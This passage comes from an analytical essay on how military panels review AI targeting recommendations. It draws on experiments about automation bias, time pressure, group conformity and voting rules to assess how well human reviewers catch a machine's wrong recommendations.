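The study also reports that cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Most of these trials probably did not show algorithm aversion, although the study uses that term for them. If about half of the advice was correct, that rate would mean that the cadets failed to follow nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them must have already had the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer.

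The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and worked alone with no lives at stake. The design could not detect errors of omission. The researchers think West Point's training helped but say they cannot prove it. The public data also date from 2022, before the cadets' generation had spent three years with widely available AI tools. The result is encouraging about cadets but much less informative about a tired panel three weeks into a campaign.

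*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a less encouraging result. In the study, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online took part in a simulated drone campaign. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, some marked as containing enemies and others as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said which mark it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

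When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Accuracy in these disagreements fell from an initial average of 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. The final online figure is worse than chance because most first answers were right, so the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

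Holbrook's participants had no deadline for their final decision and gave their own answer before they learned the robot's, but neither protected them from giving way to it. They had nothing to check because the marked images were gone and they had only an uncertain memory of them. In the easier West Point trials, the cadets could compare the aircraft's features with a guide. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but this difference in evidence is a likely reason Holbrook's participants gave way so much more often. A panel member who has plenty of time but only the system's summary is in much the same position as they were.

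People may not recognise this in themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often questioned a machine's moral understanding, and none of them described following it blindly. But a reviewer can distrust a machine's moral judgement and still accept its claim about who is in a building. This is dangerous for a panel, because the whole decision may rest on that factual claim.

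### What a shorter deadline does

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to vary the deadline and keep the task the same. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues gave people recruited online logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. An AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time and an inferior or wrong one otherwise. Some people saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In the main experiment, with 316 participants, half had on-screen timers that suggested a limit of 60 seconds for each puzzle.

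| AI's recommendation | Timers | Average time | Average score | Flawed advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 86 seconds | 66% | |
| None | Yes | 44 seconds | 51% | |
| Shown with the puzzle | No | 76 seconds | 77% | 41% |
| Shown with the puzzle | Yes | 41 seconds | 74% | 59% |
| Shown after a first answer | No | 79 seconds | 79% | 36% |
| Shown after a first answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 76% | 44% |

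Time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 points without AI, but by only 3 points with AI advice. The drop was smaller with advice because the AI was usually right and people working fast relied on it more. But people under time pressure who saw the recommendation at the start followed flawed advice 59 per cent of the time instead of 41 per cent. Skitka found the same pattern, in which the overall score does not show what happens when the machine is wrong.

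An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 159 people, found no significant rise in reliance. Each person alternated between working with and without a timer, and those who had worked with one stayed quick after it was removed. If reviewers behave similarly, they could keep working quickly after the busiest week of a campaign is over.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied *anchoring*, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and move too little away from it. Participants who had more time to decide anchored less on the AI's answer.

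Time pressure has had mixed effects on how doctors use AI advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. In 7 per cent of cases, experts abandoned a correct initial estimate after wrong advice from the AI. This was no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), another experiment in pathology, also found that participants relied more on AI advice under time pressure.

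Other experiments give less consistent results. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 Belgian cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide on simulated drone strikes. They expected the shorter deadline to increase reliance on the AI, but report no such effect on the decisions to attack. However, they cite a study by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions detected fewer wrong recommendations with 12 seconds than with 25. They also cite Rieger and Manzey's study of luggage screeners as a warning about over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short.

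Some of the disagreement may arise because experimenters shortened different parts of the task. Swaroop and colleagues summarise work by Cao and others, in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving people less time to study the problem did not consistently raise their reliance on the advice, while giving them less time to reconsider after seeing it usually lowered their reliance, presumably because they stuck to their first answers.

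A shorter deadline generally makes decisions worse, but not always by making reviewers rely more on the machine. People in a hurry tend to accept a recommendation if they see it before making their own judgment and checking it takes work. If they have already committed to a judgment, they may instead ignore advice that would have corrected it. A military panel usually sees the recommendation first, so the more likely danger is that it will approve the recommendation without checking it properly.

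None of this shows how many minutes a reviewer needs for a targeting file. The slowest group in Swaroop's main experiment averaged 86 seconds on a puzzle with all the facts on screen. But a panel member may have to open an old satellite image, find a newer one, read an intercept and ask who translated it.

### How many people a thousand recommendations need

Suppose a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, slightly below the figure Kurilla gave for Central Command. Five panels working around the clock have 5 × 24 × 60 = 7,200 minutes, or 7.2 minutes for each recommendation. That time has to cover reading, discussion and the vote, and breaks and shift handovers would reduce it further.

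The number of panels needed is the number of recommendations a day times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day and rounded up. With five members on each panel and three eight-hour shifts, a thousand recommendations a day require the following staff.

| Minutes for each recommendation | Panels | People on duty | People over three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
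| 7.2 | 5 | 25 | 75 |
| 20 | 14 | 70 | 210 |
| 60 | 42 | 210 | 630 |

Spending twenty minutes on each recommendation would take 210 people, which is plausible for a large armed force, though some of them must be lawyers and experienced analysts, who are scarce. The true number would be higher because panels also need time for meals, handovers and waiting for files. If these take a quarter of each shift, the force needs 19 panels, or 285 people over three shifts, not counting cover for days off. A commander with five panels who wants twenty minutes for each recommendation can approve at most 360 a day.

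If the records include the number of recommendations a panel handled in a shift, anyone judging an approval afterwards can divide the length of the shift by that number to get the longest average time the panel can have spent on each. If the average is two minutes, most files can't have had a thorough check, though a particular file may have.

### Protecting the review, and what it costs

One remedy is to have each member judge the images and reports before seeing the system's label, score or recommendation. Members could first write down what they think the place is and who is there. In Swaroop's experiment under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice followed flawed advice 44 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for people who saw the advice at the start.

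This took them 55 seconds instead of 41, about a third longer. If a military review slowed by the same proportion, twenty minutes would become nearly 27, and the thousand recommendations would need 19 panels instead of 14. Unlike the people solving the puzzles, panel members know that a file reached them because somebody or something thought it was a target, so hiding the label does not make them neutral.

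People who answer before seeing the AI's advice also often reject good advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People kept a correct first answer in 80 per cent of the cases where the AI contradicted it, but they changed a wrong first answer in only 34 per cent of the cases where the AI was right.

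Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI each answer separately and, if they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. They calculated from people's existing answers that this would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate overall than showing people the AI's advice. A second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the data.

But the tie-break has a serious fault when the decision is whether to kill. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for people who received advice directly. In effect, the AI's answer counts as one of three votes, so a wrong answer prevails if just one person makes the same mistake.

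A panel could keep the independent judgements but drop the tie-break, so that any disagreement between a member and the system delays the strike for further checks. In Berger's paper, the AI was wrong in about 23 out of 100 cases. The person disagreed with it in 13 of those, and also in 21 cases where the AI was right. If targeting were similar, this rule would delay roughly 13 wrong strikes and 21 correct ones, while 10 wrong recommendations would still get through because the person had made the same mistake. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how quickly the checks can resolve a disagreement and on what an enemy does in the meantime.

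A minimum review time is easier to introduce, since software can reject any vote cast before the time is up. Rastogi's results support giving people more time, but Holbrook's participants had unlimited time and still deferred to the robot in most cases when it contradicted them. A minimum helps only if reviewers have something to check, and bored members can wait without opening the file. It also delays obvious cases as much as doubtful ones.

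Panels could spend more time on the recommendations where it is most useful. With 7,200 minutes for 1,000 recommendations, they could spend 4 minutes on each of 800 and 20 minutes on each of the other 200. Rastogi and colleagues tested a version of this by giving people more time when the AI's confidence was low. This helped people reject wrong advice in those cases, though overall performance was roughly the same as under the other ways of dividing the time. But when time is divided by the system's own confidence, its most confident mistakes get the shortest reviews. Panels would do better to choose cases for longer review by facts that don't depend on that confidence, such as old images, a single source or nearby homes.

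A minimum review time does little without a daily cap on recommendations, because the queue will grow until somebody shortens the reviews. The argument for a cap rests more on arithmetic than on experiments. An organiser should first decide how long a proper review takes, then count the panels, and work out from these how many recommendations they can review each day. Officials describe war plans that seem to start with the number of targets instead.

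A cap can do serious harm. With five panels and a twenty-minute review, 640 of the thousand recommendations would have to wait each day, and some of those would be for lawful targets. A missile launcher that moves away overnight may fire on a town in the morning. A commander can reasonably ask for an urgent procedure when troops or civilians are under attack, as long as the record shows which strikes used it. Delay usually does less harm when the target stays where it is, as bunkers and depots do. Raising the system's threshold would also shorten the queue. In the invented population described earlier, the higher threshold cut the number of people flagged from 2,580 to 1,298, but it missed 400 more combatants. At twenty minutes each, the reviews would take about 433 panel-hours instead of 860.

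Training adds less delay, and the evidence for it is fairly good when it covers the errors themselves. In a second flight-simulator experiment, with 144 students, Skitka compared three briefings. Students told only that they *could* check the aid followed an average of 3.84 of its six wrong instructions. Those told that they *must* check it followed 3.31, and those also taught about errors of omission and commission, and how to prevent them, followed 2.59. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction nor working in pairs had any effect on these errors.

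A short explanation prevented more errors of commission than an order or a prompt did. But the students who received it still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and it did not reduce errors of omission. The experiment counted only these two kinds of error, so it does not show whether the trained students also became slower or refused more good instructions. Armed forces that already display a reminder to verify should not expect it to help much.

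Experience probably helps too. The pathologists in Rosbach's study relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience and were more confident in their unaided estimates. Reliance seems to be a fairly stable habit, at least over a short period. Swaroop and colleagues could predict who would follow flawed advice in the second half of a 20-minute session from how people had behaved in the first half. Among people who relied on the AI too much, those under time pressure scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw the advice at the start and 70 per cent when they had to answer before seeing it. An organiser who cannot use the slower method for everyone could test the reviewers and reserve it for the people and difficult files that need it most.

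## How the group should discuss and vote

Five people who spend twenty minutes on a file together could have reviewed five files separately in that time. A panel is therefore worth the extra time only if it catches mistakes that one person would miss. Two experiments that compared groups with individuals, all using machine advice, found no such benefit, and in one of them the groups caught fewer mistakes than the individuals.

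### Groups and individuals with the same advice

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. They saw eight facts about each defendant, such as age, criminal record and current charge, and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial program that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. Another 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each defendant in a chatroom and had to agree on an answer. Everyone first practised on eight defendants, learned that COMPAS was right about five of them, and then judged six more.

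| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as COMPAS | 60% | 73% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was right | 63% | 76% |
| Followed COMPAS when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Gave the correct answer | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first three differences are statistically significant and moderate, at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. The difference in correct answers is not significant. The catch rate was 47 per cent for individuals and 32 per cent for groups.

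Groups gave about as many correct answers as individuals because COMPAS was right about only 57 per cent of the defendants in the pool, and following its wrong predictions cancelled most of what the groups gained from following its correct ones. If COMPAS had been right nine times in ten and everyone had followed it at the same rates, groups would have been correct about 72 per cent of the time and individuals about 61 per cent. The groups' better overall score would then have hidden their worse results when COMPAS was wrong, as happened with the students in the flight simulator.

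If three people each followed a wrong prediction 53 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority would follow it about 55 per cent of the time. The groups followed it 68 per cent of the time, so majority voting explains little of the gap between individuals and groups. Something in the discussion probably made the groups rely on COMPAS more.

In an exploratory reading of the chat logs, Chiang and colleagues found that many groups began by discussing the COMPAS prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend, which was the first message in every chat. One group opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." Other members formed an opinion from the facts and then cited COMPAS as support. Some groups used it as a tiebreaker. In one, a member leaned towards predicting that the defendant would reoffend and another disagreed. A third wrote, "since we can't agree, let's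 just go with the machine", and the first gave way. A panel that settles disagreements this way is relying on the recommendation it is supposed to check.

Another group, however, quickly agreed to overrule COMPAS after one member pointed out that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Groups that correctly rejected a wrong prediction were more confident than individuals who did so (4.09 against 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups accept the machine's answer when everyone has a weak opinion and the opinions conflict, and reject it when one member confidently disagrees. If they are right, how often a panel catches the machine's errors depends heavily on whether a member who confidently disagrees speaks up.

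Discussion also narrowed the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, while for groups the gap was 1.8 points.

Afterwards, participants learned which answers had been correct and divided the credit or blame on a pie chart. The researchers scored an equal share as 1. For correct answers, people who had worked alone gave themselves 1.10 and COMPAS 0.89, while group members gave themselves 1.01 and COMPAS 0.96. For wrong answers, the two sets of people did not differ significantly in how much they blamed themselves or the machine. Group members were more generous to COMPAS when things went well, but there is no sign that they blamed it more when things went badly. (An equal share was a half for someone working alone and a third for a group member, so members of a group could accept a full share and still accept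 less.)

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulator were as likely as people working alone to miss events that an automated aid had missed, and as likely to follow its wrong instructions. In this experiment, the one with three briefings described earlier, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and worked through multiplication problems. Across the experiment, participants followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54 per cent. If both members of a pair had checked independently and either could have stopped the other, pairs should have followed only about 29 per cent.

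The multiplication problems made it harder for the second person to help, but members of a real panel also have other work. A companion study at NASA found the same kinds of error in crews of professional pilots, which shows that a second trained person does not eliminate these errors. The study had no pilots working alone, so it does not show whether a second person reduces them.

One possible cause is *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Something similar could happen on a panel if each member assumes that another has opened the original image.

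### Conformity, rank and the first speaker

Members may also notice a mistake and keep quiet, or persuade themselves that it isn't one. In Solomon Asch's classic experiment, people judged the lengths of lines while everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer. According to the summary in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants went along with the others in 37 per cent of trials on average, even though the right answer was easy to see. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for conforming. People may think the others are more likely to be right (*informational* conformity), or they may want to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing (*normative* conformity). Both are likely on a targeting panel, because the other members may well know more and may also be senior.

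Tsuchiya and Baba studied how people respond when several AIs give advice. In their first experiment, 260 people made 50 predictions each about other people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was right 70 per cent of the time. In two of the three tasks, people with three AIs were more accurate than people with one, and five AIs brought no further gain.

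Unanimity had a large effect. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when at least two of the three AIs on a panel gave the wrong one.

| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

One dissenting AI made people far more likely to keep a correct answer. Part of this increase may come from the cases, because the researchers did not choose when the AIs would disagree, and a case that misled all three AIs was probably more misleading for people too. More disagreement did not always help. When five AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy in any task.

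These participants faced machines, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of what a human colleague's dissent would do. But it is still relevant to the running case, in which each member voted yes partly because the other four agreed. If one of them had said that the building looked like a school, the others might have found it easier to act on their own doubts.

A junior officer who privately disagrees with senior officers may still agree in public to avoid trouble, which psychologists call *compliance*. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied compliance with 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" chosen at random. In one version, an AI in the group chat argued against the majority's view. In another, juniors could also privately send the AI objections, which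 it reworded and posted as its own.

The counterarguments improved the atmosphere of the discussion and people's satisfaction with it. When juniors could also send objections privately through the AI, they took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied, even though the channel was meant to protect them. Lee and colleagues set out to measure people's experience of the discussion, not whether groups chose correctly, so it is unclear whether the juniors' extra contributions led to better decisions. Participants also held their ranks only for the length of the experiment, so they had much less to lose than an officer whose superior will write the next promotion report.

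Speaking order probably matters for the same reasons. In Chiang's groups, the machine's answer always came first, and many discussions started from it. If the senior officer then endorses the machine's recommendation, a junior analyst who disagrees has to contradict both the officer and the recommendation.

None of these experiments tested a military panel. The West Point cadets who classified aircraft worked alone. Skitka's pairs were students, and Chiang's groups were anonymous members of the public who had little expertise and met once, in a chatroom. Chiang and colleagues warn against applying their results to experts who know one another and work together for a long time. Military experts should be better at spotting a bad recommendation, but they also work under a real hierarchy, and nobody can tell from these studies which effect would be larger. The experiments do show that an armed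 force should test its own panels rather than assume that adding people helps them catch more bad recommendations.

### How many objections should stop a strike

Suppose each of five members would object to 60 per cent of wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of sound ones. If they judge independently, we can use these rates to calculate how often any voting rule would block a strike. Under a *single-member veto*, where one objection blocks the strike, a wrong recommendation gets through only if all five members miss it. The chance of this is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. In general, if each of *n* members objects with probability *p* and *k* objections are enough to block a strike, the chance of blocking it is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*.

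The table gives the results for five members. In the third column, all five defer to the machine together half the time and judge independently the other half. In the fourth, they always judge independently, but each catches only 40 per cent of wrong recommendations.

| Objections needed to block | Catch rate, independent members | Catch rate, members defer together half the time | Catch rate, weaker members | Sound recommendations blocked by independent members |
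|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (a veto) | 99% | 49% | 92% | 41% |
| Two | 91% | 46% | 66% | 8% |
| Three (a majority) | 68% | 34% | 32% | under 1% |

A majority vote catches only slightly more wrong recommendations than one member would alone. A veto catches nearly all of them but also blocks two in five sound ones. Requiring two objections to block a strike, a rule armed forces could easily adopt, catches most of what a veto would and blocks about a fifth as many sound recommendations. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, a veto would let 1 wrong strike through and block about 369 sound ones. Requiring two objections would let 9 wrong strikes through and block 73 sound ones, and a majority vote would let 32 through and block 8.

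The choice between these rules depends on how much harm results from blocking sound strikes. If the targets are depots, a commander can give up many strikes for each family the panel saves. If the targets are rocket crews about to fire on a town, blocking 369 sound strikes could lead to more civilian deaths than the panel prevents by blocking 99 wrong ones.

If all the members of a panel defer to the machine together half the time, the panel's catch rate is halved under any voting rule. Adding members does not fix this, because even a panel of fifty would still miss at least half of the wrong recommendations. An organiser who has to choose between adding two members to a panel of five and making the existing five judge separately should therefore make them judge separately.

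Deference also makes a unanimous vote weaker evidence. Suppose again that 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong. If five independent members all vote yes, the chance that the recommendation is wrong falls to about 0.2 per cent. If the five defer together half the time, as in the second panel, a unanimous yes lowers the chance only to 6.6 per cent. A yes from one independent member would lower it to 4.7 per cent. On these numbers, a 5 to 0 vote from the second panel gives an investigator weaker evidence that the strike was sound than a yes from one independent member.

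In the column for weaker members, a majority catches 32 per cent of wrong recommendations, less than the 40 per cent that one member would catch. This follows from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. If independent voters are each more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is more likely to be right than any one of them, and the reverse is true if each is more likely to be wrong. Members need to be more likely right than wrong on the wrong recommendations specifically, because reviewers who judge 95 per cent of all files correctly may still miss most of the wrong recommendations.

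No voting rule can make up for poor reviewers. The individuals in Chiang's study caught 47 per cent of COMPAS's mistakes. If five of them voted independently, a majority vote would catch 44 per cent. If any one of them could veto a prediction, the group would catch 96 per cent, but it would also reject about 90 per cent of the correct predictions, because individuals rejected 37 per cent of those.

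The voting rule can also change how people vote. Under a veto, a member may leave others to do the unpleasant job of objecting, and if only one member objects, colleagues who want the strike know whom to pressure. A veto also lets one stubborn or badly informed member stop every strike. Under a majority rule, a member who expects to lose may not bother to object.

A veto is much easier to accept if an objection can send the file back for a check without cancelling the strike. Somebody who has not voted should do the check, using evidence that did not come from the system. The panel could then vote again, with two objections rejecting the target for good. Under the assumptions above, one objection would send back about 470 of every 1,000 recommendations. If each check took twenty minutes, the checks would take about 156 hours, enough to occupy six or seven more reviewers or teams for 24 hours.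 If that is too much work, the organiser can recheck only files with two objections, or raise the system's threshold so that fewer files reach the panel.

### Voting on the conditions one at a time

If a panel votes separately on each condition that a lawful strike has to meet, it can approve every condition even when all its members oppose the strike.

Suppose a strike is allowed only if the target is legitimate, the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and no less harmful option would achieve the same result. Members A and B think the target is a civilian. C and D accept the target but think the strike would kill too many bystanders. E thinks the strike meets the first two conditions but that the panel should wait until night, when the street is empty.

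| Member | Legitimate target? | Harm not excessive? | No less harmful way? | Supports the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vote | 3–2 yes | 3–2 yes | 4–1 yes | 5–0 no |

Each condition passes, so the panel's procedure approves the strike. If the chair had asked whether the strike should go ahead, all five members would have said no. They reject it for different reasons, so no single condition gets enough votes against it to fail. Legal theorists call this the *doctrinal paradox* because courts with several judges can run into it when they vote on the elements of a case. It can happen even when the votes are counted correctly and everyone acts in good faith.

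There is still a serious argument for voting on each condition separately. If every member is more likely to be right than wrong about each condition, then by Condorcet's theorem the majority is more reliable than a single member on each one, so the panel might be right to approve a strike that no member would approve alone. Separate votes also leave a record of the panel's reasons for anyone who later reviews the decision.

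The argument is much weaker when the panel is deciding whether to kill. A vote of three to two that a man is a combatant leaves a good deal of doubt about him, and a strike cannot be undone. Some members may also be better placed to judge than others. If A and B are the two intelligence analysts, three other people have overruled them on the question they know most about.

Small doubts about several conditions add up even for one person, and a form with a ticked box for each condition would not show this. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of three conditions and their doubts are unrelated, they should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

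Chains of sign-offs are especially vulnerable, because an analyst may clear the target's identity, a lawyer the estimate of harm and a weapons specialist the choice of bomb, without anyone having to judge the strike as a whole. Members should record their view of every condition and then vote separately on the strike itself, which should go ahead only if all the conditions and the strike pass. This adds only one question, but it will block some strikes that voting on the conditions alone would have approved. In a chain, the last person to sign should state that all the conditions hold together and should see every doubt that earlier signatories recorded, including those too weak to block approval.

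### Ballots, speaking order and devil's advocates

A *secret first ballot*, in which members write down their judgement before anyone speaks, is the most direct way to stop them from copying one another when copying does most damage. Members can also vote before they see the machine's answer. In the medicine puzzles described earlier, this made people less likely to follow flawed advice.

But a first answer does not protect anyone if the panel member can quietly drop it. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants all answered before seeing the AIs' answers, and most of those who had been right changed their answers when three AIs unanimously contradicted them. Any objection on the first ballot should therefore send the file for a check, and discussion alone should not be enough to withdraw the objection. Otherwise a 4 to 1 ballot can become a 5 to 0 vote without anyone learning anything new about the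 target.

Separate judgements take time, and objections lead to extra checks. Lee and colleagues point out that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because an unusual opinion identifies the person who holds it. If only one of five panel members reads Arabic, the others can easily tell who objected to the translation. Still, a ballot can hide the first votes long enough for everyone to commit to a view.

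Letting junior members speak first takes almost no effort. The case for it is mostly inferred from research on conformity, since none of the experiments above varied the speaking order. It stops juniors from adapting their views to the commander's stated opinion, though they can often guess that opinion, and the second junior can still copy the first. It works best after a written ballot. In a staff cell, where only the commander decides, this order matters more than any voting rule, and the commander should hear every adviser before giving an opinion. In a chain of sign-offs, the software could hide earlier approvals until the next person has recorded a judgement, while still showing the evidence those approvals relied on.

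Members also need to tell one another what only they know. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 138 groups of three, each choosing the best of three job candidates. Everyone saw some of the facts, and each member also had facts the others lacked. The information each person held pointed to a different candidate, so a group could identify the best one only by putting the private facts together. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. A targeting panel can face one when the analyst knows that the source has lied before, the lawyer knows that a nearby clinic has reopened, and neither fact seems decisive alone.

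Without an AI facilitator, 32.6 per cent of the groups unanimously chose the right candidate; with one, 56.5 per cent did. The facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It did not know which candidate was best. The result was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each person privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without it.

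This is the best evidence that how a discussion is run can improve a group's answer. The researchers tested the summaries, prompts and counterarguments together, so nobody knows which helped. The groups also had no machine recommendation to resist, and their bonus rewarded unanimity. Groups with the facilitator were much more likely to agree unanimously, which is good when they are choosing between candidates but could be dangerous when one person's objection should stop a strike. A human chair could easily copy one part of this by asking each member, before the discussion turns to the verdict, what they know about the target that is not in the shared file.

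A panel can also appoint a *devil's advocate*, a member whose job is to argue against the majority. This gives one person permission to disagree, but Lee and colleagues list several weaknesses. The advocate often does not believe the argument, risks being shunned for challenging powerful colleagues, and cannot voice doubts that other members have kept to themselves. After a few weeks, members may also come to treat the objections as a formality. Rotating the job would spread the risk of being shunned, and asking the advocate to find one piece of evidence against each recommendation would make it harder to object only for show. Finding that evidence takes time, so a panel that can't spare it for every file should reserve the advocate for the doubtful ones.

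A machine can play devil's advocate without the fear of colleagues that a person might feel, but the results so far are modest. Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave 120 groups another task about reoffending, with advice from a prediction model. A chatbot based on GPT-3.5 argued against the model's recommendation in some groups and against the majority's first opinion in others. It either made its points once at the start or kept replying during the discussion.

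Of the four chatbot designs, only the one that kept challenging the model's recommendation made groups significantly more accurate than groups without a chatbot. The gain was small (about 0.14 on a standardised scale) and only just significant, and with four designs tested, it could easily be luck. A targeting panel would most want a design that makes groups follow the model less often when it is wrong, but none of the four did so significantly. The design that challenged the model also made discussions longer, and its participants rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without a chatbot did (3.82 against 4.41 out of 5). Some participants ignored the chatbot when it repeated itself.

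The chatbot was old by current standards, and a newer model would probably produce better arguments. But like the AI "red team" discussed earlier, the newer model would need its own source of information to detect, for example, that a building is now a school.

A machine advocate may also help members who disagree feel less alone. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) studied groups with senior and junior members. After working with such a system, one junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Another thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, deciding without the AI would take less energy. An organiser trying one should have it challenge the recommendation, not the members, and keep it only if the panel's catch rate rises.

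The choice of members might matter as much as any of these procedures. In Chiang and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the 13 groups whose members had judged defendants in clearly different ways beforehand agreed with COMPAS 60 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the other 79 groups. The 13 groups were not reliably more accurate, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few groups. For a targeting panel, it would make more sense to look for members with different sources of information, because an analyst with a separate feed can contradict the system on the facts.

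## How to keep each member answerable for the vote

Ballots and vetoes help only if members use them, and people who share a decision have less reason to use them. In the running case, each of the five members gave the other four as a reason for voting yes, so an investigator who wanted someone to explain the strike would find only people who had relied on one another.

### Feeling responsible, making an effort and taking the blame

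*Diffusion of responsibility* means that each person feels less responsible for a decision when others share it. People often use the term for two other effects of sharing. Members may put less effort into checking, and outsiders may blame each member less when a strike goes wrong. Each effect can occur without the others. An analyst may feel fully responsible for every strike and still leave a colleague to check the satellite image. Another may check every file carefully even though no inquiry would blame her individually.

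El Zein, Bahrami and Hertwig argue in *Shared responsibility in collective decisions* that people decide together partly because sharing a decision reduces their regret, stress and risk of punishment. Some of this relief may be useful, since people who approve strikes for months have to be able to keep working. The paper calls its evidence mostly circumstantial, because few studies have directly examined why people choose to decide in groups.

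John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) reports the best-known experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Students in separate rooms talked over an intercom until one speaker, actually a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who believed that nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62 per cent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 per cent among those who thought four others were.

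If five people each act 31 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 84 per cent. That is almost exactly the chance that a person acts when nobody else is present, so the other four people do not make action more likely. A panel that needed three of its five members to act would act only 18 per cent of the time.

When all five panel members share the job of reviewing the file, each can assume that somebody else is doing the tedious part, although having an assigned job ought to make them less prone to this than bystanders. An organiser can reduce this diffusion of responsibility by putting one member's name beside each specific check, such as finding a newer image of the building and reporting its date, before the panel opens the file.

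Dividing the work may make each member feel less responsible for the result. Prisons often split an execution into small tasks for different members of a team. *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process* (Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo, 2005) surveyed prison staff in three southern American states about *moral disengagement*, the ways in which people stop judging themselves for doing harm, such as disowning responsibility or dehumanising the victim. Execution teams showed the most disengagement, staff who comforted the families and the condemned prisoner showed the least, and guards with no part in executions fell in between. The survey compared people in different jobs, so it can't show that splitting the task caused the disengagement. Killing someone might have the same effect even if one person did the whole task.

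A chain of sign-offs splits a strike into parts in much the same way, so nobody in it has to think of their own part as a decision to kill someone. This is another reason to make every member vote on the whole strike.

### What a machine adds

Members may not notice that they are checking less. In Skitka's flight simulator study, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one, yet both groups reported equal effort. If a commander asks reviewers whether they still take the job seriously, they will probably say yes and believe it, even if they have stopped checking the machine's recommendations against other evidence.

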